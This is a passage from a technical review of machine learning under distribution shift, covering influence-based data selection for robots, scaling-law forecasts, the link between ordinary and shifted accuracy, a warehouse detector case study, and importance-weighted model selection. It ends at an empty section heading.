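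In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to robots that learn from human demonstrations. All their demonstrations succeed, so they ask which ones lead the robot to succeed on its own. They run the trained robot repeatedly, counting each success as +1 and each failure as −1, and estimate how strongly each demonstration encouraged the actions the robot took. A demonstration gains value if it encouraged actions in successful attempts and loses value if it encouraged actions in failed ones. One can then drop the lowest-ranked demonstrations or add the highest-ranked ones from a new batch.

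In one task, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. For the test, the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution. The robot could not perceive this change, which made sliding unreliable. The original robot always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers chose its training data by influence, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 attempts, about as often as a robot trained on data chosen by someone who knew which strategy each demonstration used.

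Methods that scored demonstrations by quality did badly here. They gave lower scores to the pick-and-place demonstrations because these varied more, so the robot kept sliding the bin. Another method, which learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones, could not run because there were no successes.

The result depended on the data already containing the strategy that worked, and it was based only on failures. The pick-and-place demonstrations ranked higher because they had not contributed to the failed slides, and the scores did not show that they would work. If both strategies had failed with the altered bin, the same calculation would still have favoured pick-and-place.

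Influence can also expose a spurious correlation. In a second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed horizontal pulls, and the robot often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when that made the upper book fall. Removing the demonstrations with the worst influence raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84%.

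This method requires a series of attempts under deployment conditions. Agia and colleagues used 25 for each real task. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Failing 25 times with a recycling bin does little harm, but doing so with a car in traffic would be too dangerous. Calculating the influences also takes about as much computation as training the robot. The method does not determine how many demonstrations to keep. On one simulated task, about 15% of the data was enough, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse.

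### Choosing what to label next

Choosing data is harder for a developer with a large pool of unlabelled images, because an example's influence depends on its label, which is still unknown. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions from a group of separately trained networks in place of the missing labels. The method estimates how much each candidate would help with a goal the user chooses, such as lowering the error on unlabelled inputs from the deployment conditions. It then requests a label for the best candidate, retrains the model and repeats the process.

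For a broad class of models, a candidate's score is how far it would move the model in a direction that serves the goal, multiplied by how wrong the model currently is about it. An image that the model already gets right therefore scores near zero, however relevant it looks.

On handwritten digits, the method typically needed 1,150 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,589 for a standard method that picks the images a model is least sure about and 4,522 for random selection. To reach 80% accuracy, this method and the standard one needed almost the same number of labels (108 and 109), and they performed about equally well on film reviews.

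None of these labelling tests involved a shift, since the test digits came from the same collection as the pool. In the paper's only experiment with a shift, the method chose training settings instead of images. The paper's deployment goal also assumes that the relation between input and answer is the same in the source pool and in deployment. If the decomposition of Cai and colleagues shows that this relation has changed, a model trained on labels from the source pool will learn the wrong answers, no matter how well a method chooses which examples to label.

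### Collecting when the deployment site is hard to reach

Developers sometimes cannot gather much data where a model will be used. For example, a household robot will operate in private homes, but its makers can record demonstrations only in laboratories and mock kitchens. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses influence to choose what to record in those substitute settings.

Their system first gives a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, a video of the target task and a list of the available rooms and objects. The model proposes tasks to demonstrate, and people record a few demonstrations of each. The system then estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's error on a small set of demonstrations from the target site, and averages the results by task:

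U(φ) = (1 / |D_φ|) · Σ I_k

D_φ is the set of demonstrations recorded for task φ, and I_k is the estimated benefit of demonstration k. People record the next batch for the task with the highest U. The system then recalculates everything, because a task loses value once the data cover it well. From time to time, the vision-language model receives the ranking and proposes new tasks.

Dass and colleagues tested GUILD in simulation on three target tasks, collecting data only from 16 other scenes. GUILD matched or beat every alternative they tried, including collecting at random and dividing collection evenly among the vision-language model's proposals. They also asked eight roboticists to plan a collection with the same information and budget. On average, the roboticists did worse than GUILD and about as well as the even split, although some beat GUILD on particular tasks.

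The physical tests used six mock rooms and four target tasks, with 20 attempts for each trained robot. Training on tasks that GUILD chose from an existing store of 49 worked better than training on the entire store, even though the store included data from the target room. As in the hospital results, more data was not always better. When GUILD could freely specify new tasks, it raised average performance by about 25% over the even spread.

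All of these tests used some demonstrations from the site that was supposed to be hard to reach. GUILD needs three to five of them for the simulated tasks and 15 to 50 for the physical ones, and training drew half of its examples from them. For the task that used 50, the paper's settings imply that about 190 more demonstrations were recorded elsewhere, so roughly a fifth of the total came from the site.

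The estimated benefit is also an imperfect guide. Dass and colleagues compared the average U of different datasets with the success rates of robots trained on them. The rank correlations were 0.75 and 0.78 for two of the simulated tasks but −0.23 for the third, where success rates differed little between datasets. One reason U may not match success is that it measures how closely the robot imitates the target demonstrations, and a robot can still drop the cup after imitating most of the movement well.

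### Weighing benefit against cost

GUILD picks the task with the highest benefit per demonstration, regardless of how long one takes to record. A developer can easily correct for this by dividing the benefit by the recording time. In a hypothetical example, a kitchen demonstration is worth 2 units and takes 5 minutes, while an office demonstration is worth 3 units and takes 15. The kitchen gives 0.4 units a minute and the office 0.2, so the developer should record in the kitchen first, although GUILD would pick the office.

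Choosing which data to label also costs money. Yao and colleagues' method needed about 3,400 fewer labels than random choice to reach 95% accuracy, but it retrains the model after every label. If a specialist charges $5 a label, that saves nearly $17,000, which would pay for a lot of computing. For digits that anyone can read at a glance, choosing at random might be cheaper.

### Estimating how much more data a goal needs

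Before paying to collect a dataset, developers usually estimate how large it must be by training on several smaller amounts of data, fitting a curve to the errors and extending it to the target error. The curve is often a power law, in which each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage.

The labelling results of Yao and colleagues can be used to check whether early results predict how many labels will be needed later. With randomly chosen examples, 80% accuracy took 150 labels and 90% took 901, so halving the error took about six times as many labels. If the next halving also took six times as many, 95% accuracy would take about 5,400 labels. It actually took 4,522, so the forecast was 20% too high. For their own method, the same calculation gives about 1,650 labels, which is 43% more than the actual 1,150. These forecasts are fairly good, but they look ahead by only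 one halving of the error and involve no distribution shift.

Errors in the other direction can be much worse. Suppose the true error is

0.04 + 2/√n

where n is the number of examples. A developer measures 14% with 400 examples and 9% with 1,600. A power law through these two points predicts that an error of 5% will take about 10,000 examples, when it will really take 40,000. It also predicts that about 20,000 will bring the error down to 4%, which no amount of data can do. The two measurements fit the power law perfectly and give no hint of the floor.

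Small measurement errors matter just as much. If chance had made the two measured error rates 15% and 8%, the forecast would be that about 4,500 examples are needed to reach a 5% error, compared with about 62,000 if the rates had been 13% and 10%. Measurement errors of this size are common, since a test set of 400 examples has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when the true error rate is 10%.

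Rolf and colleagues' scaling law includes an error floor and separate terms for each group, which make the curve more realistic but harder to fit. Alloula and colleagues refitted the law to their chest X-rays and found that the fitted values changed greatly with small changes in the data. They estimated the floor at zero for both frontal and side views, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance of disease would score 0.69 on the same error measure, so the fit could not show how low the error could go. They think the law is hard to fit when some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the data. They used straight lines instead, which show whether a group's share matters but cannot predict how many examples are needed to reach a goal.

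A forecast also applies only to the conditions in which the developer measured the errors. A curve fitted to errors on daytime images describes how daytime errors fall, so forecasting night errors requires testing on labelled night images. Buying data in batches limits the damage from a bad forecast. After each batch, the developer can measure the error again on a fixed set of deployment examples, refit the curve, and stop buying when the next batch would cost more than the improvement is worth.

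## Does the model that scores best on ordinary tests also do best under changed conditions?

By default, developers choose the model that scores best on a validation set drawn from their own data. This works on many datasets, because the models that score higher on the validation set also do better under deployment conditions. But there are important exceptions, and a developer usually can't tell in advance whether a new deployment will be one of them.

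### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of ordinary and changed conditions, they trained many models on the same source data, measured each model's accuracy on a test set from each condition, and plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. The models ranged from nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, to large modern networks.

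The points lay close to a straight line in most cases. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under changed conditions that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Source data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat of the test set with new photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
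| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras absent from training, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The models usually did worse on the shifted test, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more source data only moved a model along the line. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line, as it did for the wildlife cameras.

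### Why the accuracies are rescaled

A straight line through raw percentages would eventually pass 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both accuracies before fitting the line:

z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. On this scale, the points lie much closer to a straight line.

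Miller and colleagues also describe a simple case in which such a line must appear. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two round clouds of points, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. A model's rescaled accuracy is then the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α, multiply the spread by γ, and also push the centres in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions, a random direction almost certainly runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so the push hardly matters. That leaves

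Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, models with ordinary accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% score about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% under the shift. All three models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models. It fails if someone picks the shift to lower those particular models' scores, or if the pretraining data contained information about the shift. Real photographs also don't form round clouds, so the argument shows one way a line can arise but doesn't explain the lines in the table.

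### Where the line broke down

For tissue slides, accuracy on familiar hospitals had no linear relationship with accuracy on a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it a lot but did not eliminate it.

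One possible cause is that many images come from the same slide and look alike, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by testing models on altered copies of a small set of photographs, and the accuracies under changed conditions became more scattered.

Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. The theory predicts a linear relation if the shift changes only the scale of the variation in the data, not its pattern. Consistent with this, noise that followed the photographs' own pattern of variation gave a better fit, with an R² of 0.93.

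### What the line would justify

When models' accuracies under ordinary and changed conditions fall close to a rising line, a developer can choose the model with the best ordinary validation accuracy and expect it to be at or near the top in deployment too. After testing a few models under both conditions, the developer can also predict how the others would do under changed conditions from their ordinary accuracy. The developer has little reason to look for a better selection criterion unless some candidates have effective robustness, meaning they are more accurate under changed conditions than the line predicts.

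Developers cannot use the line to estimate how large the drop will be until someone has labelled some deployment data. The line also doesn't show whether the best candidate is good enough to use. And there was no obvious sign beforehand that the relation would fail for tissue slides but hold for satellite images.

### How noisy labels can reverse the relation

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets*, found that on real data, models with higher accuracy on ordinary tests can do worse under changed conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one way this can happen, which requires both wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, parts of the input that have nothing to do with the answer.

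Suppose someone has labelled a clear picture of a cat as a dog. A model trained until it fits every example can't get that label from the cat's shape, so it has to use something else, such as a speck in the corner. Relying on such details reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary test images, but reduces it more when changed conditions alter many of these details at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The sign of the score is the answer. Some features fully determine the correct answer, and the shift leaves these alone. The proof then requires three things of the trained classifier:

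- Every nuisance feature that it uses has a weight of at least some minimum size.
- On average, the shift pushes these features against their weights, so the score moves towards the wrong answer.
- The classifier's correct answers have small enough margins for the push to overturn them.

In a made-up example, a classifier gives each of 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1, and a shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score changes by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, so an input that was correctly classified with a score of 2 falls to −3 and is misclassified. If the classifier had used only ten nuisance features, the score would have changed by 0.5 and the input would still be classified correctly. An extension of the proof requires only some inputs to have small margins, and the more inputs that do, the higher the error under the shift.

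More training data can widen the gap between accuracy on ordinary tests and accuracy under changed conditions. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, a larger training set always raised ordinary accuracy. When the labels were noisy, it also lowered accuracy under changed conditions, because a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

The same reversal appeared with real images. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the type of land use to the region, then tested them on images without that added link. With clean labels, the networks that did better on the ordinary test also did better under the shift. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability one half and trained the networks until they fitted every label, the relation was negative. It was positive again, though weaker than with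 clean labels, for networks that did not fit all the noise because they were smaller, more constrained or stopped training earlier.

Few datasets have labels that noisy. In a dataset of handwritten digits with an added link between colour and label, accuracy on ordinary tests and accuracy under changed conditions were positively related at low levels of label noise and negatively related only at higher levels. A developer with fairly clean labels is less at risk from this mechanism, and one with noisy labels can reduce the risk by stopping training before the model fits every example.

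### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

The evidence that scores on ordinary and shifted tests rise together comes from benchmarks, which may be too easy in one respect. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. But if the shifted test set comes from another hospital where patients also have tubes, relying on the tube raises both scores, and the model still fits the trend.

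In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Models that are more accurate on ordinary tests often stay more accurate after a shift, but the paper shows that this relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the relationship, so they argue that a good score on them is weak evidence that a model ignores spurious correlations. They suggest building tests from events that disrupted the usual patterns, such as a pandemic.

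A benchmark may still be useful when models' scores on ordinary tests and under changed conditions fall along a line. For a developer who expects only new cameras of a familiar kind, it may contain the same sort of shift the developer will face. A benchmark without such a line isn't necessarily a good test, since the scatter for the tissue slides may come partly from having too few distinct images.

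In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks where plotting models' accuracy on shifted images against their ordinary accuracy gives a rising line. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test images each one classified correctly. They then searched for a large subset of these images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another group, so the result is not just a quirk of the models used in the search.

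The largest effect was in chest X-rays, where models were trained on four collections and tested under changed conditions on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77%, it was −0.60. Other datasets had smaller subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower: about a quarter of the wildlife camera images, nearly half of a set of online comments, and 6% of a set of sketches.

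Accuracy under changed conditions can rise with accuracy on ordinary tests overall, even if it falls on most of the data. Suppose that, between the weakest model and the strongest, accuracy falls by 2 points on 77% of the images and rises by 20 points on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, by −0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 20 ≈ 3 points. A correlation can also be strongly negative when the loss is small, as with the 2-point fall here.

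The researchers searched for these subsets, so it matters whether the images share anything besides the result. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the selected images were not simply the hard ones. For the wildlife cameras, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out tended to show a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. A developer whose cameras will work mainly at night could therefore pick the wrong model by trusting the overall correlation.

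The relation between accuracy on ordinary tests and accuracy under changed conditions can also curve without reversing. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), when the training data contained a spurious correlation, models' accuracies on two parts of a population, plotted against each other, formed a moon shape instead of a line.

### When ordinary tests cannot separate the candidates

Models that score practically the same on ordinary tests may still behave very differently under changed conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a way of building models underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests.

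The simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.8 and D = 2 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Models with these two sets of values fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 8% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%.

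In the chest tube case, using the wrong clue improves the ordinary score. Here, the candidates may include a model that would work well in deployment and scores as well as any other, but the score can't identify it. Training doesn't reliably favour that model either. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained classifiers on handwritten digits with an added feature that stood for the background colour. The digit alone was enough to get every answer right. Even so, the more often the background matched the answer in training, the worse the classifier did once the researchers reversed the match.

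D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practice by training two image classifiers many times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. For BiT, they changed the random numbers only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

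| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strong change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The best of 50 copies will typically score a little over two standard deviations above the average, so choosing it would gain about 5 points on pixelated images but only about half a point on ObjectNet's real photographs. For this network, the random numbers therefore mattered much more for some artificial changes than for a natural one.

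These results are compatible with the line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracies differed widely, and the more accurate model nearly always did better under the shift. The copies of ResNet-50 differed in ordinary accuracy by about a tenth of a point, no more than chance would produce. Ordinary accuracy can therefore help reject weak candidates, but it can be unreliable for choosing among models with nearly equal scores.

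The medical experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not seem to explain the difference. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in accuracy on different skin types. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four types that D'Amour and colleagues checked, and there was only modest evidence against chance for the fourth.

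D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, each using a different choice among genetic variants that usually occur together. All did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. How they ranked on this group was almost unrelated to how they ranked on people of other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

### Three detectors in a warehouse

An experiment at Amazon shows how much similar candidate models can differ in performance under changed conditions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied lifts that carry goods between floors on forks in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*. A fork with a bent or displaced tine can cause a crash. Engineers would normally collect and label images at every warehouse and train a model there. The researchers wanted to label images and train a model only in a laboratory, then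 use it elsewhere.

They tried to make the warehouse images resemble the laboratory ones. After comparing several camera positions, they chose a frontal view from a tripod on the floor. It showed one fork at a time, the spacing of the tines in both directions, and the lift wall behind the fork, which would probably look similar elsewhere. They used software that captured an image when something moved through a small region of the picture, so that the fork was always in about the same place.

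Liu and colleagues trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images and tested them on another 1,467. Each detector marked two parts of each tine, and a fixed rule checked their spacing and alignment. The system reported an anomaly if these measurements were outside set limits. Because the detectors' test scores were so close, Liu and colleagues expected all three to find anomalies about equally well.

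They then tested the detectors in a working warehouse, Facility B. On one of its two lifts, the lowest fork position was about a metre above the floor, and maintenance work could have endangered a camera below, so they mounted the camera near the existing security cameras. They moved the trigger region to match and added steps to the rule because two forks now appeared in each image. The results come from 1,089 images of 20 forks in one lift.

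| Detector | Laboratory: average precision | Facility B: accuracy | Facility B: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% | 6.6% |

The detector with the best laboratory score also did best at the warehouse, so the default rule of choosing the top scorer would have picked the right one. But the detector with the second-best laboratory score did by far the worst at the warehouse, and no one could have predicted that from the 0.4-point difference between their laboratory scores.

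The fall from 95.3% to 3.2% may overstate how much performance worsened, because the two figures measure different things. The laboratory score is for marking parts of tines, and the warehouse score is for the final decision about a fork. One misplaced part can trigger a false alarm. If an image had ten parts and the detector placed each correctly 99% of the time, about 90% of normal forks would pass. At 90% per part, 35% would pass, and at 70%, only 3%. A moderate loss of precision in placing parts could therefore make the final decisions much less accurate. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurate those decisions were in the laboratory, so the detectors may already have differed there.

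### What the warehouse test left out

The warehouse images from Facility B seem to have contained no real anomalies. For each detector, the accuracy (the share of all images judged correctly) and the false-positive rate (the share of normal forks wrongly reported as anomalies) add up to 100%, as they would if every image showed a normal fork. The rates also correspond to 399, 1,054 and 72 false alarms out of all 1,089 images.

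If the test at Facility B contained no anomalies, it measured only false alarms. A system that never reported an anomaly would have scored 100% and beaten all three detectors. It remains unknown whether Grounding DINO would detect a bent tine at Facility B, though detecting such damage is the system's purpose.

The study also does not show how much the camera position and the timing contributed, because Liu and colleagues ran all three detectors at the warehouse only with both. Controlling the view depends on the building. At another warehouse, Facility A, wiring kept them from putting a camera near the floor. A wide-angle camera fixed to the wiring could not show all the parts of the fork clearly, and they estimated that covering the varied backgrounds there would take more than 100,000 training images.

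To remove the remaining false alarms, they propose reporting a fork only after two anomaly predictions, which they expect to bring the false-positive rate to zero. They have not tested this, because the system could not yet tell the forks apart. Each fork had about 54 images, about four of which triggered false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, a normal fork would have about a 92% chance of triggering at least two. The rule would have to require two alarms close together, and even that would fail if something about a particular fork kept triggering false alarms.

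### Can architecture explain the difference?

Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's success to its architecture. It processes images with a transformer, which learns which regions of an image to combine. The other two detectors use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which transformers were more robust.

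Three detectors are too few to support this explanation. If architecture had no effect and the ranking were random, the only transformer would still rank first one time in three. The two convolutional detectors also differed by 60 points, twice the gap between Grounding DINO and Mask R-CNN, so something other than whether a detector is convolutional or a transformer has a large effect.

Pretraining is one possible cause. Public versions of Grounding DINO were trained on large collections of images with text, and Liu and colleagues do not say what data each of their detectors was pretrained on. Chance in training is another possible cause, since they report only one result per detector. Miller and colleagues' broader comparison gives little support to architecture as the cause. Their convolutional networks and transformers followed the same lines relating ordinary test scores to scores under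 changed conditions, while pretraining sometimes moved models to a different line.

A fairer test would put a transformer and a convolutional network into the same detector, pretrain both on the same images, and train each several times. It would also need warehouse images of damaged forks. Until someone runs such a test, a developer has good reason to compare several architectures, but not to assume that the transformer will be the one that works at the new site.

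## How can a model be chosen without labels from the deployment conditions?

Developers often know something about the deployment conditions before they have any labelled examples from them. For example, a transport service has a timetable, and a camera at a new site produces unlabelled images from the first day. For some kinds of shift, this information is enough to correct a validation score. Developers who know nothing about the new conditions can still test candidate models on a domain they left out of training, but this has helped less than one might expect.

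### Weighting the validation errors

Suppose the developers of detector A have also trained a detector B, which misses more pedestrians by day but fewer at night.

| | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed in validation (10% at night) | Missed in service (50% at night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Detector B | 8% | 20% | 9.2% | 14.0% |

Detector A has the lower validation error, so the default rule selects it. In the service, A misses 85 more pedestrians per 1,000 than B would have.

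The same validation set can give the right ranking if the developers count some errors more heavily than others. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply the error on each input by its importance weight:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The weight is the input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the source data. A day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and a night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Detector A's weighted error is then 0.9 × 0.556 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%. The same calculation gives 14% for detector B, which therefore has the lower weighted error.

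To see why this works in general, let ℓ(x, y) be the model's error on an example, such as 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The expected weighted error on the source data is a sum over all inputs and answers:

E_p[w(x) · ℓ(x, y)] = Σ p(x) · p(y | x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ q(x) · p(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ q(x) · q(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= E_q[ℓ(x, y)]

p(x) cancels in the second line, which requires that every input found in deployment also occurs in the source data. The third line replaces p(y | x) with q(y | x), which is allowed because a covariate shift leaves the relation between input and answer unchanged. The result is the expected error in deployment. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, how it was trained or how errors are scored.

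Sugiyama and colleagues combined the weights with cross-validation, in which developers split the labelled data into parts, train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They first tried the method on artificial problems with a known shift. Over 1,000 repetitions of a classification problem, the settings chosen by weighted cross-validation had an average error of 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation. Choosing settings using the test labels would have given 9.0%.

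The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues used recordings of brain activity from five people to predict which of two commands a person intended. These signals drift between sessions. Weighted cross-validation chose a better setting than ordinary cross-validation on three of 14 datasets and did equally well on the other 11. The three gains were between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, or about one recording in a test set of 112. On six of the datasets, no available setting beat the default, which limited the possible gains.

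### Why large weights make the estimate unstable

The weighted error is right on average over many validation sets, but a developer has only one. Suppose it contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them at night. Each pedestrian the detector misses at night adds 0.5 percentage points to its estimated error, while each one it misses by day adds less than 0.06. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the 100 pedestrians at night.

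A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, calculate as

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 1,000 pedestrians this comes to 360, so the weighted set is roughly as informative as 360 labelled pedestrians from the service. Weighting raises the standard error of detector A's score from 0.9 points to about 3.1.

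The weighted estimate quickly becomes less reliable as night images become rarer. If only ten of the 1,000 pedestrians appeared at night, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. One more miss at night would raise a detector's estimated error by 5 points. On average, A would miss four of the ten and B would miss two, but if their errors were independent, A would still have the lower estimated error about 22% of the time.

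In practice, developers usually have to estimate the weights as well. Lawal and colleagues compared exact and estimated weights in a related method, which predicts a range for a quantity and declines to answer if the weight is concentrated on too few labelled examples. They knew the exact weights for six datasets because they had created the shift themselves. On these, the method declined 28% of the time with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. It declined because there were too few relevant examples, which better weights would not have fixed.

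### No overlap, or a changed relation

If the validation set has no night images, p(x) is zero for half of the deployment inputs, and the second line of the proof fails. Every day image gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The weighted errors are 2.5% for A and 4% for B, so both are far too low and the ranking is wrong. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5. It doesn't show up in the effective sample size, which stays at its maximum because all the weights are equal.

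Concept shift invalidates the third line instead. Suppose the source labels treat people on electric scooters as vehicles, but the transport service needs its detector to mark them as pedestrians. The images are the same, so the weights don't change, and a detector that ignores scooter riders keeps its good score. Lawal and colleagues encountered this problem in jet engine data, where the target engines had a type of fault that was absent from the source data. The target and source sensor readings overlapped widely, so the weights looked reasonable, although the same readings now corresponded to a different remaining engine life.

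Weights also correct only for differences in the variables used to compute them. If nights are rainier in the service than in the validation set, weighting by time of day doesn't correct for the difference in rain.

### Deep Embedded Validation

For images, the weights have to come from a classifier that separates source from deployment images, like the one Cai and colleagues used. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability c of coming from deployment, the image's weight is c/(1 − c). A probability of 0.90 gives a weight of 9, and 0.99 gives 99. The weights become more extreme as the two sets become easier for the classifier to separate.

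*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Deep Embedded Validation, which reduces this instability in two ways. The method is designed for networks trained on labelled source images and unlabelled deployment images together, usually with a penalty for representing the two sets differently. The first change is to calculate the weights from each candidate network's own internal representation instead of from the images or a general-purpose network. Source and deployment images are more similar in that representation, so the weights are less extreme.

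The second change uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If they average more than 1 in a particular validation set, the set happens to contain too many deployment-like examples, and the error estimate is probably off in a predictable direction. You and colleagues therefore subtract a correction:

estimate = mean(w · ℓ) + η · (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(w · ℓ, w) / Var(w)

Suppose chance put 120 pedestrians at night into detector A's validation set instead of 100, and that A missed exactly 5% by day and 40% at night. The weights would average 1.089 and the weighted error would be 26.4%, about 4 points too high. Since η is −0.444, the correction is −0.444 × 0.089, or −3.9 points, which returns the estimate to 22.5%. Over many validation sets, the correction would reduce the variance of A's estimate by about 36%. The correction can't help if there are no night images, because the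 weights then have no variance.

You et al. tested the method on VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings and the deployment images are photographs, and on Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from three sources. For each criterion, the table gives the selected network's accuracy under deployment conditions.

| Selection criterion | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error, no weights | 66.4% | 82.6% |
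| Importance weights from a general-purpose network | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| Deep Embedded Validation without the correction | 70.2% | – |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Labels from the deployment conditions | 72.6% | 88.2% |

Selecting models with Deep Embedded Validation worked almost as well as selecting them with deployment labels. On VisDA, selecting with ordinary importance weights did 12 points worse than selecting without weights. You et al. attribute this to the large gap between renderings and photographs.

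The method can underestimate a network's error, though these results don't show it. The proof now requires that the internal representation relate to the answer in the same way in both sets. A network can violate this requirement and still make the two sets look alike, for example by placing photographs of buses among renderings of trains. The weights would then be moderate and the estimated error low, but the network would misclassify the buses. Cai and colleagues' second network for satellite images had a similar problem.

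### Tests on simulations and engineering data

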